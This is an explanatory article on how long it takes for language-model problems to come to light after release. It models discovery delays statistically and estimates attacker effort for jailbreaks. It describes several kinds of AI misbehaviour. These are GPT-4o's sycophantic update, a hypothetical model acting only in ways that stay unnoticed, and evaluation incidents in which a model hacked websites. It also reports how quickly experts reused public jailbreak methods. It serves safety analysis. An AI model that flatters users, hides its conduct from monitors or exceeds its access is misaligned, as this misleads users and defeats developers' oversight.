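# How long language model problems take to be discovered after release

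## What discovery latency is and its four stages

Release-to-discovery latency is the time from the day a language model is released with a behavior to the day somebody knows about that behavior. A language model is a program that responds to text with text, computer code, or commands to other software. It learns from examples, so its developer cannot read through it and list what it will do. Developers test it before release instead, but some problems show up only when the public uses it, on a scale that no test approaches. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, had 500 million users a week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

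People find many jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should refuse, within hours of a release. Some behaviors that appear only in a rare context take months to find. Most of the difference comes from how often ordinary use triggers the behavior, how much people use the model, and how hard anybody is looking.

### Exposures, triggers and deliberate search

An *exposure* is one use of the model in which the behavior could have occurred, usually one message or one conversation. The *trigger* is the input or circumstance that brings out the behavior, such as a phrase, a language or a file format. It can also be something other than the user's input. One fault in Anthropic's programming assistant, discussed below, occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. *Trigger rarity* is how small *p* is, where *p* is the chance that one exposure brings out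 the behavior.

An occurrence is not yet a discovery, because the person looking at the output may see nothing wrong. Anyone can tell that a reply has come in the wrong language, whereas a made-up court citation looks just like a real one. How likely a person or monitor is to recognize the behavior with the output in front of them is its *observability*. It is one part of the *noticing probability*, *q*: the chance that one occurrence gets recognized *and* reported to someone who can act on it. (Plenty of people see something odd, shrug, and ask again.)

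Jailbreaks usually involve little waiting, either for the problem to occur or for someone to notice it. An attacker tries one input after another and reads each reply to see whether it worked, so the attacker notices a jailbreak as soon as it occurs. The number of attempts therefore matters more than the number of users. This is how people could claim to have jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-5 so soon after its release in August 2025. A *universal jailbreak*, which works across a whole range of forbidden requests, is harder to find than one that works on a single request. An attacker who succeeds may also keep quiet, and then the developer learns nothing.

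### Five dates, four gaps

The history of a problem has five dates:

- **T₀:** the behavior ships.
- **T₁:** it first occurs in use.
- **T₂:** someone first notices it as a problem and reports it.
- **T₃:** someone traces it to a cause.
- **T₄:** someone makes it public.

Between them lie four gaps, one for each stage: occurrence, noticing, attribution and disclosure. The latency is their sum:

T₄ − T₀ = (T₁ − T₀) + (T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₂) + (T₄ − T₃)

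That total is the *public's* latency. The *developer's* latency is T₂ − T₀, which is usually shorter because the developer knows of the problem once a report reaches someone there who can act. The two can differ by months, so the statement that a problem "took three weeks to find" is ambiguous unless it specifies who found it. The dates do not always come in this order. A user who posts a strange reply online on the day it appears discloses the problem before anyone knows its cause. The disclosure gap is then negative, but the stages still add up to the total.

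The five dates do not include the day of the fix, because a developer can withdraw a bad update without understanding what went wrong, or can need weeks to repair a fault it already understands.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer updates a chat assistant on March 1 by adding a glossary to its *system prompt*, the instructions the developer places before every conversation. The glossary has the Portuguese terms for teaspoon and tablespoon mixed up. When a parent asks in Portuguese how many milliliters of medicine make a teaspoon, the assistant answers 15. The right answer is 5, so the child gets three times the intended dose.

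People hold a million conversations a day with this assistant, and one in four million hits the trigger. Before release, the developer ran 10,000 test conversations that resembled ordinary use. The chance that at least one of them hit the trigger was about 1 in 400. The behavior's rate was far below the test's *detection floor*, the rate below which a test or sample cannot be expected to show a behavior.

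With these numbers, the first occurrence takes four days on average, so suppose it comes on March 5. But 15 is a plausible number, and only one parent in twenty checks it against the package and writes to the developer. Reports therefore come every 80 days on average. Suppose the first arrives on May 20, when about twenty families have received the wrong dose. Engineers find the glossary entry on June 1, and the developer publishes an account on June 9. The public's latency is 100 days and the developer's is 80. Both include the 76 days between the first wrong answer and the first report.

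Small changes to the example change which stage takes longest. Suppose the assistant answers 500 milliliters, which no parent would believe, and the first parent to see it complains the same day. The noticing gap drops to zero. If the trigger is also fifty times rarer, nearly all the delay comes before the first occurrence. If the trigger is as common as before, but the developer shipped several other changes that week and cannot reproduce the error, attribution takes longest. If the engineers find the cause in two days but the developer says nothing until it documents its next model, disclosure takes longest.

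| Version of the story | Occurrence gap | Noticing gap | Attribution gap | Disclosure gap | Developer's latency | Public's latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong dose | 4 days | 76 | 12 | 8 | 80 | 100 |
| Absurd dose, trigger fifty times rarer | 200 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 200 | 220 |
| Absurd dose, several changes in the same week | 4 | 0 | 45 | 8 | 4 | 57 |
| Absurd dose, cause found quickly, late announcement | 4 | 0 | 2 | 120 | 4 | 126 |

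There is some evidence about which of these patterns is typical for failures that produce no error message, but it is narrow. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies silent failures in one production agent system, in which a language model carries out recurring jobs such as writing digests. Detecting such a failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. People reading the output caught about 70% of the failures, with remarks like "this digest looks shallow". Automated tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test had caught would never have entered the collection. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), also about a production agent system, people had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to detect past incidents, with a median of several days. The noticing gap seems to be the main concern in systems like these, although many of the faults in the first study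 lay in the software around the model, and neither system had a user base like ChatGPT's.

### When the clock starts

Discovery latency should often be counted from a later update rather than from the model's launch, because the update may have introduced the problem. OpenAI launched GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. On April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI recounted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that by Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. The developer's latency was therefore about eleven months from launch but three days from the update. The three-day figure is the meaningful one because the behavior people complained about had not shipped before the update.

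In the same case, the dates were out of order because disclosure began before attribution was complete. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28, gave a first public account that week, and on May 2 published a longer one in which it still called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment".

Even the shipping date can be unclear. In a *staged rollout*, a developer releases a change to a small share of users first and then gradually to more, so people get it on different days. OpenAI had also run an *A/B test* before the launch, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while the others keep the old one. Some users had presumably already seen the flattery during that test. The sensible convention is to measure latency from when the change first goes out beyond a test group, and to treat the test as a chance to catch the problem before then.

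A change can also leave the model alone entirely. Anthropic brought its model Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code, its programming assistant, in February 2026. Over the next weeks users complained that the assistant had become worse. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the product, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a date for each:

- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. It reversed this on April 7.
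- On March 26 it shipped a feature, meant to make resuming an idle session faster and cheaper, that had a bug. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that told the model to be brief, which hurt the quality of its code. It removed the line on April 20.

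Anthropic published its joint explanation on April 23, which was 50, 28 and 7 days after the respective changes. A notice in the product had announced the first change, a new default, from the start, so the delay was in recognizing it as a mistake. Measuring only from the February launch would have made the three problems look like one long decline. Users experienced roughly that, because each change affected a different part of the traffic at different times.

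Outsiders often cannot tell when a model changed. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Software developers who use a model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another, request it by a name that the provider can switch to a newer version without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Outsiders can say only that the shift happened sometime in those two months. Even that conclusion requires care, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. An earlier comparison of GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which the same paper describes, found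 that answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the questions were repeated.

### Why latency matters to a claim of safety

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in such industries keep the document up to date from first design to decommissioning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed safety cases for the most capable AI systems. Under this proposal, a safety case states its objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which it holds, and the system is considered unsafe until the arguments are convincing.

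A clean record is one kind of evidence. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reasoned that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for high-stakes work, that warning signs would probably have appeared if any of them had been coherently pursuing goals at odds with Anthropic's intentions. No such signs had appeared, and Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor, so Anthropic concluded that it was unlikely to have such goals either.

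This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the models having been in use for longer than such a problem takes to notice. That premise is most plausible for a goal that a model pursues everywhere, because *p* is then large and people have many chances to catch it. It is less plausible for a behavior confined to rare contexts, and Anthropic called its case against "context-dependent" misalignment somewhat weaker. In the medicine example, reports come every 80 days on average, so the chance of none in the first 60 days is e^(−60/80), or about 47%. A developer who received no reports in that time, over 60 million conversations, would have learned very little about that glossary. A record also leaves out behaviors that nobody has found yet, a gap in the data that statisticians call *censoring*.

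A model that deliberately avoided detection would be worse still, because it would push *q* toward zero. In the same report, Anthropic acknowledged that a model could in principle act only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months after public release, though it thought this very unlikely at the capability level of the time. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave the track-record argument less weight for the company's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's earlier assessment of Claude Opus 4 and also cited experience with previous models among its reasons for thinking hidden misaligned reasoning unlikely. It recommended better tracking of incidents, which is needed to measure how long discovery takes.

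By August 2026 there was some evidence of how quickly Anthropic notices problems. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's review of the company's assessment from that month, described evaluations in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, even though these were its own tests, where problems should be easier to notice than in the outside world. The assessment also disclosed that bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a gap in the safeguards rather than a behavior of the model, but with 133 million exchanges, too few exposures cannot explain the delay.

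## How trigger rarity and traffic set the time to first occurrence

In the medicine example, the average wait was four days because *p* was one in four million and *v*, the number of exposures a day, was a million.

### The chance of at least one occurrence

Suppose every exposure has the same chance *p*, whatever happened in the others. One exposure then passes without the behavior with chance 1 − p, and N exposures in a row do so with chance (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one occurrence is whatever remains:

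P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, which gives a handier form:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

If a behavior has probability p of occurring on each exposure, the expected number of occurrences in N exposures is pN. When pN is 1, the chance that the behavior has occurred at least once is only about 63%, so a one-in-a-million behavior has about a 37% chance of not occurring in a million exposures. When pN is 3, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 95%.

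If each exposure has probability *p* of triggering the problem, the first occurrence takes an average of *W* = 1/*p* exposures. At least one exposure is needed, and with probability 1 − *p* it doesn't trigger the problem, which leaves an average of *W* more exposures. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*. At *v* exposures a day, the average wait is 1/(*pv*) days.

If a behavior has a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring per message, and a service handles 100,000 messages a day, the mean wait for the first occurrence is 100 days. The actual wait varies a lot. There is a 7% chance that the behavior occurs in the first week, a 50% chance that it occurs by day 69, and a 5% chance that it still hasn't occurred by day 300. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, the same model would produce the behavior about 100 times a day. The mean wait would be 14 minutes, and there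 would be a 95% chance that the behavior occurs within 43 minutes.

The largest chatbot handles more than a billion messages a day. OpenAI told Axios that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives that level for mid-2025, equal to roughly 29,000 messages a second. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. By late 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If each user sent as many messages as in 2025, the total would be over 4 billion a day, but that is an extrapolation.

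| Chance per message | Mean wait at 100,000 messages a day | At 1 billion a day | At 2.5 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 days | 86 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 days | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 27 years | 1 day | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 27,000 years | 2.7 years | 1.1 years |

*p* and *v* must refer to the same kind of request. If *p* is a chance per coding request, *v* must be the number of coding requests, which is much smaller than total traffic. Coding help made up 4.6% of ChatGPT requests in the OpenAI data reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. A fault that occurs in one of every ten million coding requests therefore takes about 22 times as long to first occur as a fault that occurs at the same rate across all requests.

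A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so *p* is the chance that an exposure contains the trigger multiplied by the chance that the model then shows the behavior. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the trigger produces the behavior one time in 100, *p* is 1 in 10 million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the part of this chance that belongs to the model. They call it the *elicitation probability*: the chance that one fixed query, sampled repeatedly, produces the behavior. Many queries that look harmless when tried once turn out to have an elicitation probability below 1% but above zero. If n different queries have the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them produces the behavior is

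P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When each query has a small probability p of triggering the problem, the chance of at least one occurrence is close to 1 − e^(−sum of the p's). If queries arrive independently, the wait therefore depends on this sum, however unevenly the risk is spread across them. A few queries may account for nearly all of the sum, and Jones and colleagues find that the risk is often concentrated in the few with the highest probabilities.

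### What a clean record rules out

The same formula works backwards. Suppose N exposures have passed without the behavior. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with such a record is the one that would have produced it 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

By the *rule of three*, if no events occur in N exposures, the probability of an event per exposure, *p*, is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N.

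If all 10,000 test conversations in the medicine example had been free of dosing errors, the rule would have put the error rate below 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 errors a day. To get the limit down to 1 in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million error-free conversations, which is a month of the service's traffic. Testing in general has this problem. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, writes that avionics testing can show that the rate of unsafe failures is below some limit, but in practice the limit is not low enough.

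Testing for very rare failures takes much longer with aircraft software than with a chatbot. To be certified, the most critical aircraft software must have a dangerous failure rate of at most one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. ChatGPT gets 2.5 billion messages a day, so if a behavior appeared in none of them, a single day would put *p*, its probability per message, below about 1.2 in a billion. But nobody reads all those messages. A developer usually knows just that a day passed without *reports*, which limits only *pq*, the chance that the behavior occurs and somebody recognizes and reports it.

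"95% confidence" means that a behavior more common than 3/N would probably have appeared. The probability that *p* is below 3/N is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a low *p* was beforehand. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, recounts a strong version of this point by the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini, who argue that practical testing can make someone confident that software fails less than once in a million hours only if they were about that confident before the tests began.

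### When the chance or the traffic changes

The formulas so far assume that *p* and *v* stay constant. If either changes, pN becomes the sum of p × v over each day since release, and the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − e^(−sum).

A trigger may depend on the time of year. If a model confuses two tax forms, few errors will occur between May and December, when hardly anybody asks about the forms, and many will occur in January. A trigger may also depend on a new feature. If a model mishandles calendar invitations, *p* is zero until the developer connects it to a calendar, so the billions of messages before then cannot reveal the fault.

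Ordinary software shows this pattern. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, classified 2,770 faults that customers encountered during the first two years of a large IBM operating system by what triggered them. Faults in starting and restarting the system appeared immediately, as did errors in the documentation. Problems in working with other products of the same generation peaked almost a year later, when customers began installing products that had probably not existed when IBM ran its tests. Faults that depended on the hardware configuration or needed a heavy workload surfaced mostly well into the second year. Chillarege and Bassin infer that customers did not upgrade their hardware or push their systems to the limit until then.

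Customers had not yet done what triggered those late faults, so the faults need not have been rare in the sense of having a small, constant *p*. There is at least indirect evidence of a similar delay for chatbots. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that, in a sample of accounts created since October 2025, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The mix of requests also changes. Writing fell from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests in a little over two years, so the wait for a fault in editing or in practical advice would have been quite different in 2024 and in 2026, even with no change to the model. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can make test queries more like real ones but does not account for changes over time.

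Traffic growth shortens the time to first occurrence. ChatGPT's daily prompts rose from 1 billion to 2.5 billion in about seven months, doubling about every five months. If the small service with 100,000 messages a day grew at that pace, the 1-in-10-million behavior would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once within about 190 days, rather than 300. When traffic has doubled steadily for a long time, about half of all messages so far were sent in the latest doubling period, so three years without an incident may be mostly evidence about the last few months.

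### When exposures come in clumps

The running total accounts for change over time, but it still treats exposures as independent. They often aren't, because the same person keeps coming back with the same kind of problem.

Suppose 10,000 people each send a service ten messages a day. One person in 100,000 works with an old file format, and the model misreads it in one out of a hundred of that person's messages. Across all users, *p* is 1 in 10 million, and traffic is 100,000 messages a day, so the formula gives a mean wait of 100 days. But that figure doesn't describe a service that has such a user or one that doesn't. The chance of having at least one is only about 10%. If the service has one, that user runs into the fault after about ten days, but otherwise the fault won't occur until somebody with the old format signs up.

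A large service doesn't have this problem. With 100 million users, about a thousand people would have the old format, and the first misreading would come within 14 minutes on average, as the formula predicts. For the small service, it makes more sense to apply the rule of three to people than to messages. 10,000 users without trouble show only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 people have habits that trigger the fault. Chillarege and Bassin noticed the same pattern among IBM's customers, where a situation rare for most of them could be common for a particular group.

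Clumping matters more for language models than total traffic suggests, because many requests are alike. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) account for nearly 80% of conversations. Companies that build a model into their software may also send it the same template thousands of times an hour with only a name changed.

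Repeating a prompt helps testers find a rare behavior only when the rarity comes from randomness in the model's replies, rather than from how few prompts trigger the behavior. For example, one test might run a million different prompts once each, while another runs 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each. If one prompt in a million triggers the behavior every time, the first test has a 63% chance of finding it and the second has a 0.1% chance. If every prompt instead triggers the behavior in one reply per million, both tests have a 63% chance. A developer who reports that a model passed a million tests should therefore also report how many different prompts were used.

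### Many behaviors with different rates

Some of a released model's undiscovered behaviors occur hourly, and others would take centuries to appear. People come across the frequent ones first. The remaining behaviors are rarer, so new discoveries slow down.

Let *r* = *pv* be the average number of times a day that a given behavior occurs. When the individual chances are small, they can be added to get the total rate; Shape of Code, a blog on software faults, uses the same approximation for programs that contain several mistakes. For simplicity, suppose also that somebody notices each behavior the first time it occurs. The chance that a behavior with rate *r* is still undiscovered after *t* days is then e^(−rt).

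Now suppose that the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. As many behaviors occur between one and ten times a day as between once in ten days and once a day, and as many again between once in a hundred days and once in ten. In symbols, the number of behaviors with rates between r and r + dr is (k/r)dr, where k is a constant. Each factor of ten then holds about 2.3k behaviors. To get the combined rate R(t) of everything still undiscovered on day t, multiply each behavior's rate by the chance that it has survived, and add up over all rates:

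R(t) = ∫ r · (k/r) · e^(−rt) dr = k ∫ e^(−rt) dr = k/t

The result is simple because the r and the 1/r cancel. It also makes sense without the integral. By day 100, people have already found nearly all the behaviors that occur every few days, and those that occur once in ten thousand days add little to the rate of new discoveries. Most of that rate comes from behaviors that occur about once in a hundred days, and there are as many of those as of behaviors at any other frequency.

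Adding up the rate of new discoveries over time gives the number found between day t₁ and day t₂:

∫ (k/t) dt = k · ln(t₂/t₁)

If there are ten behaviors for each factor of ten in typical wait, k is about 4.3. People then find a new behavior every 2.3 days around day 10, every 23 days around day 100, and every 230 days around day 1,000. They find ten between day 10 and day 100, and ten more between day 100 and day 1,000. This result holds only while t is well between the typical waits of the most frequent and the rarest behaviors. After that, few behaviors are left to find, and the discovery rate falls much faster.

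Ten times as many messages make every behavior occur ten times as often, so by any given day people have found ten more behaviors. But the pace on day 100 is still one new discovery every 23 days, because rarer behaviors now occur often enough to replace those already found. The risk per message is ten times lower. A very popular model can therefore keep producing new surprises at the same pace as an obscure one of the same age, although each user is much safer.

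### The evidence from ordinary software

Evidence for such a wide spread of rates comes from IBM. In an analysis published in 1984, Edward Adams estimated how often each software fault would cause a failure, to judge whether customers should install fixes before the faults affected them. According to Ladkin, Adams used the design errors that customers had reported from 1975 through 1980, and a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation on one machine.

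Customers could report such faults only because so many machines were running. A fault that causes a failure once in 60,000 months on one machine appears about once every five years across 1,000 machines. If the software contains several hundred such faults, some customer meets a previously unseen one every few days. Testing before release is unlikely to find them. Ladkin puts the practical limit of statistical testing at faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, and 60,000 months is more than 400 times as long.

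Ladkin concludes from this that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of all failures. That seems to give the rare faults too much weight, since faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years cause few failures in total, even if there are many of them. Adams himself concluded that most of the benefit of early fixes came from a relatively small number of frequent faults, which customers found early in the software's life. For a typical user of software that had already seen hundreds of months of use, he thought it better to fix a fault only after it caused trouble.

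*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) offers an explanation for why the failure rate of large systems falls so slowly. The chance that any one bug survives t random tests shrinks exponentially with t, yet Adams had found that the chance of failure on the t-th test fell only as k/t. The paper frames its argument in terms of thermodynamics, but the core of it is short. Suppose testers trace every failure to its bug and fix it. Then the failure rate E(t) is also the rate at which bugs disappear, and it can only go down. Because it was at least as high at every earlier moment, E(t) multiplied by t cannot be more than the number of bugs removed so far. E(t) is therefore at most the initial number of bugs divided by t.

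This part holds however the rates are spread, and it can be made sharper. A bug with rate *r* contributes re^(−rt) to the expected failure rate at time *t*. That contribution is largest when r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(2.718t). A thousand bugs, whatever their rates, can therefore add up to at most 3.7 failures a day after 100 days. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that Bishop and Bloomfield had published a similar result in 1996.

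Brady and colleagues also claim that the failure rate of a large system stays *close* to k/t, but this is less secure. It requires E(t) × t to stay roughly constant over a long stretch of testing, and they argue for this by setting aside every departure that either fades quickly or changes very slowly. In a system with ten equally frequent bugs, the failure rate drops exponentially, as they themselves expect for small systems. In effect, they are claiming that large systems contain bugs of very many different rates, in roughly the proportions k/r. They find support for this in Adams's tables, but only among the less frequent faults. Among the more frequent ones, the number of faults falls off more steeply, roughly as r^(−1.5). The match also relies on their view that Adams misdescribed what his tables measured.

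In this model, the parts of a system that people seldom use contribute as much to the overall failure rate as the busy parts do, because they also get little testing. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's messages are in Icelandic, and that in each tenfold range of trigger frequency the chatbot has as many Icelandic faults as faults in all other languages together. The two groups of users would then run into new faults equally often in total, so the risk per message would be about 100 times higher in Icelandic.

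A change of users can also expose new problems. Testing removes only the bugs that the particular tests bring out, and Brady and colleagues show that it leaves behind as many as it possibly could. In their experience, a testing team soon stops finding much, and then a new tester takes over and quickly finds several important bugs. They therefore recommend that different testers work in parallel. A release to a new country or profession should likewise lead to a burst of discoveries, even if existing users have reported little for months.

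### Applying this to language models

The waiting-time calculation applies to language models with little change, because it requires only the chance of a problem per exposure and the number of exposures. The upper limit on the failure rate also applies, as long as each behavior can be counted separately and its rate stays constant.

Model behaviors are harder to count than software bugs. A bug is a mistake in particular lines of code, so two engineers can usually agree on whether two failures come from the same one. When a model flatters a grieving user and later a would-be inventor, there are no such lines to check. Counting this as one behavior or two changes both k and the number "discovered", so a log-shaped curve of discoveries could partly reflect how people grouped them.

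Repairing a language model also differs from repairing conventional software. Brady and colleagues allow for imperfect fixes by supposing, for instance, that only 85% of the expected bugs disappear, and they rely on automated tests to catch any new ones. Retraining a model can change thousands of responses at once, including ones that nobody complained about. After an update like the one to GPT‑4o in April 2025, the older version's long record applies only to behavior that the update didn't change, and nobody knows exactly which behavior that is. For behavior that did change, t in k/t should restart from zero.

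It is also unknown whether the rates of different behaviors in a language model are spread evenly on a log scale. Jones and colleagues offer a partial hint with their finding that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. But they measured how different queries bring out one behavior, while the 1/t law concerns how rates differ between behaviors. Until somebody measures those differences, k/t is a reasonable guess for an unchanged model, but not a basis for predicting the date of the next discovery.

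All of these formulas assume that users choose inputs without regard to the fault. This is roughly true of people asking about recipes and tax forms, but not of someone looking for a jailbreak, who chooses each input based on the last reply.

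## How much effort a deliberate attacker needs

Suppose a certain input gets a model past its safeguards, and ordinary users type it once in ten billion messages. On a service with 100,000 messages a day, it would take about 270 years on average for someone to type it by accident. An attacker who suspects what kind of input might work can instead try forty variations in an evening, including ones that no ordinary user would write.

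What matters for the attacker is *s*, the chance that one attempt succeeds. If *A* attackers each make *m* attempts a day, then

discoveries per day = A × m × s

and the mean wait for the first discovery is 1/(A × m × s) days. With 50 attackers, 40 attempts a day each and a success rate of 1 in 10,000, that is five days. The service's traffic does not appear in the formula. If the service grew to a billion messages a day, the mean wait for an accidental discovery would fall from 270 years to ten days. The attackers would still need five days, unless the service's popularity attracted more of them.

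The formula gives the time until an *attacker* knows of the jailbreak. If only one in four successful attackers tells the developer, the developer waits 20 days on average.

It also treats all attempts as independent and equally good, which they aren't. Attackers learn from refusals, so *s* tends to rise over a long session. A thousand people who paste the same input from a website test only one idea, and a single expert may contribute more than all of them.

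The value of *s* also depends on what counts as success, and is much lower for a universal jailbreak than for a single forbidden answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests for that family of models, explains that the company concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would increase exponentially. That is true only if a failure forces the attacker to start over. Otherwise the effort grows in proportion to the number of exchanges, and a hundred jailbreaks at ten minutes each take about 17 hours.

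### Methods that worked on earlier models

When a new model comes out, attackers can usually start with methods that worked on earlier models. If an attacker has thirty such methods, and each has a 10% chance of still working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. At five minutes per method, an attacker who finds one that works needs less than an hour on average, and trying all thirty takes two and a half hours.

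These numbers assume that the methods fail independently. If all thirty rely on the same weakness, one repair disables them all, and the chance that at least one works is 10% rather than 96%. The wait is close to zero if an old method still works, and otherwise as long as it takes to find a new one.

The professional teams that OpenAI invites to attack its models before release reuse their techniques from one launch to the next. Amateurs can also reuse existing techniques. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four leading models in 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the components of some successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

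Developers can use the same known methods to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI reports that GPT‑6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, to difficult requests drawn from real use and deliberate attacks. Old methods mainly endanger models whose developers have not tested against them.

### Hours of work and days on the calendar

Hours of effort are a better measure of a safeguard's strength than days since release. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, a jailbreak takes 1/*s* attempts on average. Dividing that by the number of attempts a person makes per hour gives the expected total effort, however many people share the work. Suppose two models have equally strong safeguards that each take 700 hours to break on average. If 350 people each spent two hours a day on a famous model after its launch, they would need one day on average, while a lone hobbyist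 spending an hour a day on an obscure model would need almost two years. This difference in attention is one reason why public claims of jailbreaks so often follow a major launch within hours or days.

In early 2025, Anthropic published the results of a bounty program that tested a prototype of its *Constitutional Classifiers*, separate models that check what users send and what the main model answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

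In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of the classifiers to the public for a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels of questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

Safeguards that had held for two months in the bounty program failed within a week of public testing. The results are quite compatible when measured in hours of effort. The public put in more than 500 hours a day, about ten times the pace of the bounty program. If a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find on average, 3,000 hours of attempts would still have a 44% chance of finding none. This is only a rough check because the systems and questions differed between the two tests.

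Hours are also an imperfect measure of effort, because an expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner does. Most of those 3,700 hours may have contributed very little.

### How long expert attackers took

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids some of this problem by using its own experts to attack many systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, the experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to help with biological misuse. They jailbroke the earlier system in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. The later one took them over 7 hours because they had to develop a new method. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop something similar.

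The second search took about 40 times as long, but on the earlier system the experts used a method that somebody else had already worked out, and the ten minutes don't include the time that person spent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that finding a *new* weakness had become 40 times harder, though it does suggest that the later system's developer had blocked the easy methods of attack. Such figures can also be unstable, because a method that takes seven hours to develop may take ten minutes to reuse on the next model if that model has the same weakness.

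Each of these times is also a single measurement, and the effort needed to find a new jailbreak varies a lot. If it varied as randomly as the waiting times in the previous section, one seven-hour search would be compatible with a mean anywhere from 2 to 280 hours, at 95% confidence.

AISI also found that some recent systems take much longer to jailbreak than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from other providers took about five hours. The time varied even more with the type of request. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

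Companies have concentrated their defenses on a few dangerous subjects, and some of the monitors around a model cover only one. A developer can therefore truthfully describe strong safeguards on one subject while users post jailbreaks of the same model on others. AISI says a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to protect, since the developer can block more without getting in the way of ordinary users. Even within a protected subject, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

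Safeguards are weakest for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can run and change a copy. Attackers can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off the monitors around it. According to the published summary of the talk, these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That figure is an average, and AISI's experts compromised some poorly defended closed models about as quickly as open-weight ones. Discovering a problem early also helps less with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot repair copies that other people are running.

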